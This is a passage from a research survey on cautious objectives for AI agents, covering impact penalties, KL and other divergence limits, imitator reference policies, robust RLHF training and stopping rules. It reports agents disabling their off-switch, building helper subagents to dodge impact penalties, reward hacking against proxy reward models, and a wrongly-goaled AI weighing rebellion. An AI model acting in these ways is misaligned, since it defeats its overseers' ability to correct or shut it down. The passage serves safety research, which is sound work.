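| The starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| The world if it had never acted | Vase |
| Doing nothing at this step, counting only losses | Off-switch |
| Doing nothing at this step, counting all changes | None |

These failures depend on the baseline the agent uses. An agent that compares the world with its starting state blocks the pallet, because the pallet's movement counts as a change. An agent that compares the world with one where it never acted rescues the vase and collects its reward, then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties, because the vase would have broken without it. Comparing each action with a single step of inaction removes both incentives.

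The penalized agents in the table looked several steps ahead. A simpler version that looked only one step ahead disabled its off-switch, because its penalty compared disabling the switch with idling for one step, after which the agent could still disable it. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the experiments' discount rate of 0.996, disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 1 before scaling. The penalty would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with an actual shutdown.

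As few as five random auxiliary rewards prevented side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tried a single auxiliary reward in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Patterns of cells in the game grow and die by simple rules. The proxy reward was for creating or removing certain cells, and it ignored any damage the agent did to green patterns. A small network produced the auxiliary reward by compressing what the agent saw into one number.

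Across four tasks, agents trained with AUP did between 28 and about 75 percent as much damage to the green patterns as agents trained without a penalty, and they earned less proxy reward in only one task. Agents penalized for any change from the starting state did less damage than AUP agents in two of the tasks where little moved by itself, but they usually earned no reward in the task where new cells kept appearing.

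### Loopholes and harmful inaction

An agent that does nothing incurs no penalty under the step-by-step comparison. Armstrong, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, describes how an agent could exploit this by building a helper. Suppose the agent wants to press a blue button, and the penalty depends on how soon it could reach a red one. The agent programs the helper to wait for two turns and then do whatever the agent wants. While it builds the helper, the agent could still walk straight to the red button, so its penalty stays at zero. Afterwards, the agent does nothing, without penalty, while the helper acts freely.

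Looking further ahead closes part of this loophole. If the calculation assumes that the agent will do nothing in future, the helper cannot distinguish that imagined future from the real one, so it is never completely unrestricted. Comparing with a world where the agent never acted also restricts the helper, but it can still go places where the agent itself would incur a penalty. Armstrong attributes the problem to basing the penalty on what the agent could do later, because the agent can reduce that penalty by restricting its own future actions. For example, an agent that locks its steering can pass close to the red button without becoming more able to press it. He constructed his cases by hand, so they show that the loophole exists but not that a trained agent would find it.

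Inaction can also be dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. The starting state is no safer as a fallback if the car takes over from a human while moving. In chaotic environments, almost any action eventually changes a great deal, so a strong penalty on change stops the agent from acting.

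Removing an agent's incentive to undo its work can also stop it from undoing damage. Lindner and colleagues borrow the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. If the penalty is calculated at each step and includes predicted effects, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't remove the penalty. The robot should close the door, whereas a robot that has rescued a vase from a conveyor belt shouldn't put it back. To tell these cases apart, an agent needs information about which changes are the purpose of its task.

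The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. If a chemical plant's controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, it may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. AUP can distinguish the two if the designer chooses auxiliary rewards that reflect the difference, but those rewards can be misspecified too. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method derived from AUP that replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from any set of overseers, but the designer still has to designate a baseline action.

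### Rare answers with enormous scores

For driving, conversation and other tasks where inaction is unsafe or useless, a designer can fall back on a reference policy. RLHF usually measures how far the agent departs from this policy by KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that an agent can sometimes gain unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true reward.

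This can happen if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The proxy scores of the reference policy's answers then have a heavy tail as well. Consider an agent that copies the reference policy except that it raises the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to its average score, since those answers all score at least t. For a large t, the KL cost is about

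(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(score > t)],

where P is the probability under the reference policy. The next table gives the cost of adding about 10 to the average score with two different tails.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost if P = 1/t³ | KL cost if P = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to gain 10 points shrinks towards zero as the agent looks for rarer answers with higher scores. With the exponential tail, which is light, it stays near 10, and no other policy could achieve the same gain with a divergence below about 7.6. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy whose KL divergence is close to zero cannot have a much better true reward than the reference policy, so the large proxy gain is almost entirely error.

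More encouragingly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and is independent of the errors, and both have light tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find a similar contrast when selecting options with high proxy scores, with no divergence penalty and with errors independent of the true value. If values and errors are normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and true value among the selected options falls to zero extremely slowly. If the true value is bounded and the errors are exponentially distributed, stricter selection eventually stops helping. If the errors follow a power law, like the 1/t³ tail above, stricter selection eventually does harm.

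Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies to language models. The scores looked consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text also found nothing extreme. Using the best result 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and the result may not hold for later reward models because the 2024 tests used fairly small ones.

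Light tails alone do not make the proxy safe. Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall under optimization, and Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors depended on the true reward. They give a simple example in which the proxy is accurate for very good and very bad answers but has normally distributed, zero-mean noise for ordinary ones. The highest proxy scores still go to ordinary answers with large errors, so strict selection gains nothing.

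A KL penalty can still help in practice. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty became unnecessary once the researchers fine-tuned the reward model to give pessimistic scores.

### Bounded rewards and stricter divergences

Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new misspecification. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits and losses really are heavy-tailed. With a capped reward, the agent is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

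A designer can instead keep the reward and change the divergence. The chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues used for their guarantee, penalizes making a rare answer common much more heavily. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table above, it is about 100,000 at the first threshold and 100 million at the second, so the penalty grows as the policy seeks rarer answers. In general, the gain in proxy reward cannot exceed √χ² times the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. This limit is finite for any tail with a finite variance.

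*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related result for the Rényi divergences, a family that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. A fixed limit on such a divergence keeps proxy gains bounded when the tails are "sub-Weibull", a class that includes some tails heavier than an exponential but no power laws. These results limit how much proxy reward an agent can gain by exploiting errors, but ensuring that the remaining gain is real requires something more, such as a correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

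Some alternatives to KL are no better. Total variation distance measures the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that an agent limited in this way raises the probability only of actions that maximize its reward. If the limit is 1 percent, the agent can take a disastrous action almost 1 percent of the time, even if the reference policy never does. Under KL, an action that the reference policy never takes would carry an infinite penalty.

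### When the reference policy is an imitator

That protection is strongest when the reference policy is the trusted person's own behaviour. In practice, developers use an imitator, a model trained to predict what people do, which gives some probability to actions no person would take. Suppose a person never takes some action, the imitator takes it 1 percent of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

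Cohen and colleagues show that an agent seeking high reward can make this much worse. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and favours those with short programs. Each hypothesis has a slightly longer variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the demonstrator will maximize the proxy reward. Until that event happens, both hypotheses fit the demonstrations equally well. The imitator therefore has to keep giving the longer one some probability, which is halved for each bit added to the program.

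If the hypothesis that the demonstrator will start maximizing the proxy after some event takes 20 more bits to describe than the hypothesis that the demonstrator will carry on as before, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the other's probability. The agent can then maximize the proxy after the event with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats. This total does not depend on how long the agent continues, because the imitator predicts more of the new behaviour once it has begun. The bound is low when the reward and the event are simple to describe, and it applies however safely the demonstrator behaved.

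Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent avoided unprecedented events because it could never rule out that the world would become worthless after one. Here, the same inability to rule out possibilities makes the reference policy permissive. More demonstrations help only extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous training datasets.

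They also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. It served as the imitator and played a student. The agent played a teacher and earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The researchers gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation.

With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, which kept the student silent too and let neutral rewards accumulate. The first few silences used much of the budget, but the imitator then predicted more silence, so continuing used little more. With a budget of 10, the agent did the same less reliably. Another language model judged the original model's teaching better in about 89 percent of comparisons with the budget-20 agent and 85 percent with the budget-10 agent.

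A divergence budget of 10 allows an agent to always do something that the imitator does in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond with silence to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the imitator. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations, even though the same budget allowed less divergence per word. Developers should therefore limit the total divergence over a conversation, not only the average per word.

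The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch an imitator to simple, unwanted behaviour with little penalty. It does not test whether the best policies for a reward are generally simple, which the theory also depends on. The theory's ideal imitator is far beyond any real system, and the only harm in the experiment was bad teaching.

### An imitator that asks for help

A stricter divergence penalizes such a switch much more heavily. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly receives no penalty under any divergence, so the imitator's own mistakes remain.

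Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. For example, if one model gives the path a probability of 0.7 and staying put 0.3, while another gives each 0.5, the imitator assigns 0.5 to the path and 0.3 to staying put. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks the demonstrator for help.

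If the set of models includes the correct one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, and it is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action the demonstrator would never take. Requests for help also become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

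The guarantee again requires the true model to be among the candidates, which are now models of a person's behaviour rather than her reward. The designer doesn't have to know what the person values, but needs a demonstrator who never does the thing to be avoided and who can help when asked. The agent may miss good strategies that no demonstrator would use. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build the ideal version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of imitators might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the main possibilities.

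## What does caution cost, and can its strength be set without the true reward?

Every method of hedging has a setting for its strength, such as the weight λ in BROIL, the fraction q in a quantilizer, or the penalty strength β in RLHF. If the hedging is too weak, the agent can still exploit the proxy, and if it is too strong, the agent misses real improvements. Recent experiments with language models have measured these missed improvements, and in some of them the hedged model did worse than one trained on its reward model without hedging.

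### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies minimax regret to RLHF and compares it with worst-case planning. For each prompt, the possible answers have proxy scores r₁, r₂ and so on. Another set of scores counts as plausible if its absolute differences from the proxy scores sum to at most a budget δ. Users may disagree about an answer, but only their average reward for it affects the result.

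Let πᵢ be the probability that the model gives answer i. Planning for the worst-case value then means maximizing

average proxy score − δ × (largest πᵢ),

because an adversary does the most harm by taking the whole budget off the most likely answer. Planning for the worst-case regret means minimizing

δ + largest (rᵢ − δ × πᵢ) − average proxy score.

Here the adversary adds the whole budget to one answer, ideally a high-scoring one that the model rarely gives, so that the model misses a much better option. The penalty in the first formula doesn't depend on which answer is most likely. In the second formula, the adversary can do more harm with an answer that the proxy scores highly, so the model gives probability to the highest-scoring answers first.

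The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives each answer below the top one a probability of (rᵢ − t)/δ if its score rᵢ exceeds a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The top answer gets the remaining probability. Usually t is set so that the amounts by which scores exceed it, including the top answer's, add up to δ. If the top answer is far ahead of several others, t can be higher, which leaves more probability for the top answer.

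For example, suppose three answers score 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 4. The threshold is 0.5, because the top two scores exceed it by 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to 4. The policy therefore picks the top answer with probability 2.5/4 = 62.5 percent, the second with probability 37.5 percent, and never the third. If the adversary adds 4 to the top answer, the best possible score is 7 and the policy averages 5.125, a regret of 1.875. Adding 4 to the second answer gives the same regret, and adding it to the third gives 1.375. A policy that always chose the top answer would have a regret of 3 if the adversary added 4 to the second.

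The table shows the probabilities of the three answers, in percent, at different budgets.

| Budget δ | Smallest worst-case regret | Highest worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 75, 25, 0 | 50, 50, 0 |
| 4 | 62.5, 37.5, 0 | 50, 50, 0 |
| 8 | 50, 37.5, 12.5 | 33.3 each |
| 20 | 40, 35, 25 | 33.3 each |

When worst-case planning uses several answers, it treats them all alike, regardless of which one the proxy prefers. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks every answer correctly, even with wrong scores, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case policy.

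However, a model with a perfectly ranked list doesn't need to hedge, since always giving the top answer earns the most. If the proxy swaps the top two answers, the even split can do better than the regret policy. With true values of 2, 3 and 0 and a budget of 4, the even split earns 2.5 and the regret policy earns 2.375. The theorem therefore shows that the regret policy gives up less reward when the ranking is right, but not which rule protects better when it is wrong.

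With a very large budget, both rules give every possible answer almost the same probability. Nearly all possible strings of text are nonsense, so a language model that hedged this strongly would be useless.

### Results in training

A developer cannot list every answer, so Wang and colleagues build the hedge into GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, 16 in this case, and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The regret version first adds a bonus to the scores, with larger bonuses for answers that have a high score but a low probability. In the main version, the budget grows with the model's KL divergence from its starting point, on the assumption that the reward model makes larger errors on less familiar answers.

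The researchers trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters against a proxy reward model with 184 million. They judged the trained model's answers with a larger "gold" reward model, which agreed with the proxy on 85.7 percent of answer pairs. The table gives the highest gold reward each method reached during training, measured as an improvement over the starting model and averaged over five runs. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older method that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward.

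| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO, no hedge | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, no hedge | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Worst-case planning achieved 38 percent less than GRPO with no hedge. The best regret method achieved 13 percent more than GRPO, but the simpler version, which gave the whole bonus to a single answer, achieved less. Switching from value to regret was therefore not enough by itself to make hedging better than unhedged GRPO.

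The comparison between regret and worst-case value is also somewhat uneven. The best regret run used a growing budget and settings chosen from at least 35 combinations, while the worst-case run used a fixed budget. The ensembles consisted of five small reward models of other designs, so weak members may partly explain their poor results.

Comparing methods by their peak reward also favors those without a hedge. Only someone with the gold model can tell when reward has peaked, and a developer without it might train well past that point, where hedging should help most.

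The performance lost to caution also depended on the quality of the proxy. Wang and colleagues found that all the methods performed more similarly with a reward model that agreed with the gold model on 95.2 percent of pairs than with one that agreed on only 73.6 percent, where over-optimization was more severe.

### One penalty for every answer

A hedge can also give up too much performance because it treats reliable and unreliable scores alike. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from an answer's advantage, which is its score minus the average score of its group. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error in the reward model is especially harmful when it flips the advantage's sign.

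The reward model's final layer computes each score as a weighted sum of internal features. For each answer, the researchers calculate the smallest change in those weights that would flip the sign:

Δ = |advantage| / (distance between the answer's features and the group's average features).

The method then multiplies each answer's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the strength of the hedge. If Δ is four times ε, the answer keeps 75 percent of its advantage. If Δ equals ε, the answer has no effect on training. If Δ is half of ε, the multiplier is −1, so training pushes the answer in the opposite direction.

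A standard robust objective instead has one adversary that changes the final layer once for all answers. Ono and colleagues prove that this adds a single correction to each training update, and that the correction does not depend on which signs are reliable. An answer that is clearly better than the rest of its group gets no more protection from the penalty than an answer whose sign would flip under a tiny change.

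They tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts and on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. The closest competing method with a shared adversary was AdvPO, which optimizes for the worst reward within a region estimated from the reward model's training data. The table shows the percentage of each language model's answers that a gold model rated above an answer written by a person.

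| Task and model | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble with variance penalty | AdvPO | Per-answer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
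| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than ordinary training in all four summary tests and better in both instruction tests. Ordinary training had made the models worse in the instruction tests, so a hedge had more damage to prevent there. The per-answer weights did better than AdvPO in all six tests, and better than ordinary training in all but the summary test with Qwen 1.5B. The highest score in that test was 78.3 percent, from BSPO, a method that discourages answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Several of the figures for the methods compared with the per-answer weights come from a single run, and some of the gaps are small.

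On the smallest model, Ono and colleagues also compared their method with perfectly timed early stopping. Under ordinary training, the gold reward peaked and then fell, but even the peak was lower than the final gold reward with per-answer weights. But the method did not replace the KL penalty. When the researchers cut that penalty to a tenth of its usual strength, the gold reward collapsed with or without the weights.

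The weights also work only if Δ tends to be small where the reward model is wrong. Signs did agree with the gold model's more often for answers with a larger Δ. But a mistake with a large Δ keeps nearly all its influence, so the method would do little about a fault like the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found in all their reward models.

### When optimism does as well

These mixed results fit an older theoretical finding. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, consider an agent that must choose one of several options from fixed records, with no chance to try them first. It picks the option with the highest value of

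average observed reward + α / √(number of observations).

A negative α makes the agent pessimistic about options it has seldom observed, and a positive α makes it optimistic about them. When α is zero, the agent relies on the averages.

For a suitable range of α, all three kinds of agent are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no other rule has a much smaller regret on its worst problem. If the delivery robot has records of 100 trips along the path and one through the shortcut, a pessimistic robot can lose about as much by missing a good shortcut as an optimistic one can by taking a bad one. Xiao and colleagues also show that no rule does best on every problem. For any rule, they construct problems on which its regret is many times that of another minimax-optimal rule, and this ratio grows without limit as the number of records grows.

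Whether pessimism or optimism works better depends on what the records cover. Pessimism does well if they contain many observations of at least one good option, while optimism does well if they contain many observations of every option worse than some good one, since the agent can then rule out the bad ones. The first condition is usually easier to meet. If the records cover a random five of ten options, pessimism has the better guarantee with a probability of at least 99.6 percent. If they cover one of two, that lower bound is only 50 percent.

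Xiao and colleagues need a further criterion to justify pessimism. They divide the regret on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best option's value, even when you know which option is best. Pessimism is close to optimal by this measure, while the ratio can grow without limit for the other two attitudes.

A short argument explains why. Suppose each option's true value lies within bᵢ of its estimate, and the pessimist picks the option with the highest lower bound. Then

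value of the pessimist's choice ≥ its lower bound ≥ lower bound of the best option ≥ value of the best option − 2b\*,

where b\* is the uncertainty about the best option. The pessimist therefore loses at most 2b\*, however uncertain the other options are.

Adopting this criterion means accepting larger losses where the best option is poorly known, in return for doing well where it is well known. In RLHF, the reward model often learns from comparisons between the starting model's own answers, as in Ono and colleagues' experiments. The case for pessimism is then strong if some of those answers were already very good, and weaker if training is meant to find better ones.

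### Who sets the strength?

Both RLHF studies adjust part of the hedge automatically. Ono and colleagues choose a fraction of answers, such as 40 percent, and set ε in each batch so that this fraction gets a negative weight. Wang and colleagues base their growing budget on an inequality that holds for any λ above zero:

average error under the new policy ≤ (1/λ) × [KL + log(average of exp(λ × error) under the reference policy)].

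A developer can measure the KL divergence without knowing the true reward. But how fast the budget should grow with the divergence depends on the errors under the reference policy, which she cannot measure without the true reward. If those errors have a heavy tail, the average on the right-hand side of the inequality is infinite, so the inequality gives no limit.

In practice, both teams used the gold model to fill this gap. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its gold win rate. Wang and colleagues suggest using the gold model to estimate the initial budget and tune the remaining settings, though they never used it to update the language model. The true reward also determined the penalty strength in ORPO, the method that keeps an agent near its reference policy.

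Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this when they set r, the assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward. They trained agents with several values of r and kept the value whose agent had the best worst-case return. They chose 0.3 in traffic, 0.4 in the tomato task and RLHF, 0.7 in the epidemic task and 0.9 in insulin dosing. They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose r, and that a designer who doesn't know r can't be sure which worst case is meaningful.

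However, the worst case itself depends on r. In the earlier example, a policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.25 had a guaranteed gain of 0.2 at an r of 0.6. The same policy has a guaranteed gain of 0.68 at 0.9 and −0.18 at 0.3. Liu and colleagues report each agent's worst case at the r used in its training. If they compared the candidate values of r in the same way, the highest one would always score best under perfect training, because it assumes the weakest adversary. The low values of r in three of the tasks would then result from imperfect training, and would be weak evidence of how well the proxies track the true reward.

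### Stopping early

Another way to limit the damage is to stop training before the true reward can fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule from an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The angle is 0 degrees if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 180 degrees if they rank them in opposite orders.

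The rule treats the agent's behaviour as a point, given by how often it takes each action in each state, and each reward as a direction. Training first moves the point straight towards higher proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is below 90 degrees, this also raises the true reward. Eventually the point can go no further in that direction, perhaps because the agent has stopped taking some action. The point then follows the boundary of achievable behaviour, and the true reward may start to fall.

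If the next step is at an angle φ to the proxy, it could lower a true reward within θ of the proxy once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. This happens when the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times its maximum. The designer therefore stops when this gain falls to 17 percent of its maximum if θ is 10 degrees, 50 percent if θ is 30 degrees, and 87 percent if θ is 60 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on thousands of small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. With a correct θ, the rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment.

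A designer who cares only about the average result would often reject this trade. Even if every fall had wiped out all the reward, the average loss at that rate would have been only 19.3 percent. The rule makes more sense if a fall would be much worse than a missed improvement, and the researchers recommend it mainly when avoiding a fall is essential.

The rule lost less reward when θ was small, but a designer can't safely choose a small value without knowing the true angle, because if that angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as ordinary training. Setting θ too high only stops training earlier than necessary, so a designer who is unsure of the angle has to choose a high value and accept losing more reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that she could instead collect more information about the true reward when the rule stops training, then continue with a better estimate.

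### Measuring how far to trust the proxy

The angle and the correlation both describe how well the proxy matches the true reward, so people can estimate them by judging a sample of behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues propose using expert judgement for this. To estimate Max-Min's r, a designer could draw situations from the reference policy's behaviour, ask people to score them and calculate the correlation between those scores and the proxy. If the correlation is about 0.5, 400 scores would estimate it with a standard error of roughly 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.7.

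Random mistakes in people's scores would lower the measured correlation and make the agent more cautious than necessary, while judges who share the proxy's bias would raise it and make the agent not cautious enough. Rare disasters are harder to deal with. An event that occurs once in 10,000 steps and has a true reward of −1,000 adds about 100 to the variance of the true reward, which may be more than all other events combined contribute. A sample of 400 steps would miss it 96 percent of the time, and the proxy would then look far more reliable than it is.

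These scores also cover only the reference policy's behaviour. To see what training has done, people would have to judge the trained agent, for example by comparing its answers with those of an earlier version. With 400 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a fall from 50 to 40 percent would be obvious. The developer could then strengthen the hedge or return to the earlier version. These comparisons use the true reward, but only in small amounts, and they are safe only where people can examine the answers before the answers do harm.

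A developer who uses such comparisons to choose among many settings will tend to overestimate the one she picks, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If 35 settings are equally good and each win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, the best-looking one will appear about 5 points better than it is. She therefore needs fresh comparisons to find out how good the chosen setting is.

Researchers could also test whether a setting carries over between tasks. They would tune the strength with a gold model on some tasks, apply it unchanged to new ones and compare the results with the best setting for each new task. Ono and colleagues ran a more limited test, with the same task and model throughout, in which they kept the fraction of reversed answers at 40 percent and changed the group size. The win rate was 54.7 percent with groups of 4, 60.0 percent with groups of 8 and 57.4 percent with groups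 of 16, compared with at most 26.2 percent for ordinary training. If a setting worked across tasks and reward models, a developer could use it on a new task without access to the true reward there.

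## Does caution last when training continues or the stakes rise?

Developers usually choose how cautious to make an objective for one stage of training and test that choice on tasks of modest size. They may then train the model further, and users may give it decisions with much larger consequences. An experiment published in 2026 suggests that a cautious first stage can make later reward hacking worse. A proposal from the same year assumes that a model that learns caution with small sums of money will stay cautious when it has a chance to seize power.

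### A cautious first stage

Developers often train a language model on recorded human preferences, then continue with reinforcement learning against a reward model. A common method for the first stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without training a separate reward model. As in RLHF, a higher β keeps the model closer to its reference policy. Staying close might reduce reward hacking in the second stage, because the model would start from answers the reward model can judge well.

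Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report the opposite. They used DPO to train three copies of the open model Qwen3-14B, with β set to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each copy online, on answers it generated during training, using GSM8K math problems as prompts. The proxy reward was the average score from three small reward models, and the true reward was accuracy on GSM8K.

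To measure reward hacking, the researchers divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. They added up the positive gaps over the whole run.

| β in the first stage | Cumulative gap | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

In Sahoo and colleagues' explanation of the pattern, a high β lowers the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are. The reward models disagree more about the resulting narrow range of answers, and online training then finds answers that some reward models overrate.

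### Problems with the evidence

The paper calls the rise in the cumulative gap statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but three settings of β are too few to show that. Three numbers can fall in six orders, so they would rise steadily one time in six even if β had no effect. A test that allows for either a steady rise or a steady fall needs at least five settings to reach the 5 percent level. The paper also reports no repeated runs, so the differences could reflect variation between runs.

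The evidence for the first step of the explanation is weak. Entropy after DPO was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings. Sahoo and colleagues expected the most cautious model to lose the most entropy during online training, but its entropy rose slightly.

Their mathematical argument has the wrong sign. The proposition states that entropy never rises as β rises, while the proof in the appendix concludes that it never falls. In fact, neither is true in general. The ideal DPO policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

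π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where π₀ is the reference policy and r is the reward implied by the preferences. Suppose the reference policy gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and the rarer answer's reward is 1 point higher. With a very high β, the policy stays at 90 and 10. At a β of about 0.46 it splits evenly, which is the highest possible entropy, and at lower values it concentrates on the rarer answer. The proof overlooks this because it leaves out a term for the reference policy's own probabilities.

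Disagreement among the reward models does not track the damage closely either. About four fifths of the increase in disagreement came between the low and middle settings, but about nine tenths of the increase in the cumulative gap came between the middle and high settings. The most cautious model's answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the other models' answers, although the paper attributes the damage to answers outside that data.

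The measure of damage may be faulty too. The gap was negative most of the time, meaning that rescaled accuracy exceeded the rescaled proxy, the reverse of reward hacking. For the least cautious model it fell as low as −3 million. The most likely cause is a starting accuracy of zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds about 0.00000012 to the starting value, so a later accuracy of 36 percent would become a ratio of 3 million. Because the cumulative gap ignores negative values, any step with some correct answers would then add nothing to the total, which alone could make the least cautious model look the safest.

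Finally, the experiment varied both stages at once. The online stage had its own penalty for departing from the starting model, and that penalty also grew stronger as β rose. The damage at high β could therefore come from the second penalty, or from the two together.

The experiment still gives developers a reason to test whether a cautious first stage protects a later one. The guarantees for quantilizers and divergence penalties do not show that it does, because they limit how far an agent moves from one fixed reference policy. In this experiment, the online stage measured departures from the model that DPO had produced. If each of two stages can make an action at most 10 times as likely as it was at the start of that stage, the action can end up to 100 times as likely as it was originally.

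A replication should vary the two penalties separately and report the raw proxy scores and accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues call for five to eight values of β, at least three runs of each, and other models and tasks. The replication should also measure accuracy on problems the model has not seen in training, because the original online stage drew its prompts from the GSM8K test set.

### Aversion to gambles over resources

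Every method so far tries to make an agent pursue the right goal or do little harm with an imperfect one. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, starts from the possibility that training produces a capable AI with the wrong goal, such as making paperclips. If its developers will shut it down once they notice this goal, the AI has little to lose by rebelling.

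Developers could give the AI something to lose by paying it to cooperate and letting it spend the money largely as it likes. But this would be extremely expensive if the AI maximizes its expected resources. If it thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning control of the universe, it will refuse any offer worth less than half the universe.

Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose also training AIs to be averse to gambles over resources such as money and computing power. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. This aversion differs from doubt about the reward, because an AI can have it while being completely certain of a wrong goal. The training is meant to make the AI prefer a likely small payment to an unlikely large one, whatever it wants the resources for. Thornley and MacAskill present this as an extra safeguard, alongside efforts to give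 AIs good goals.

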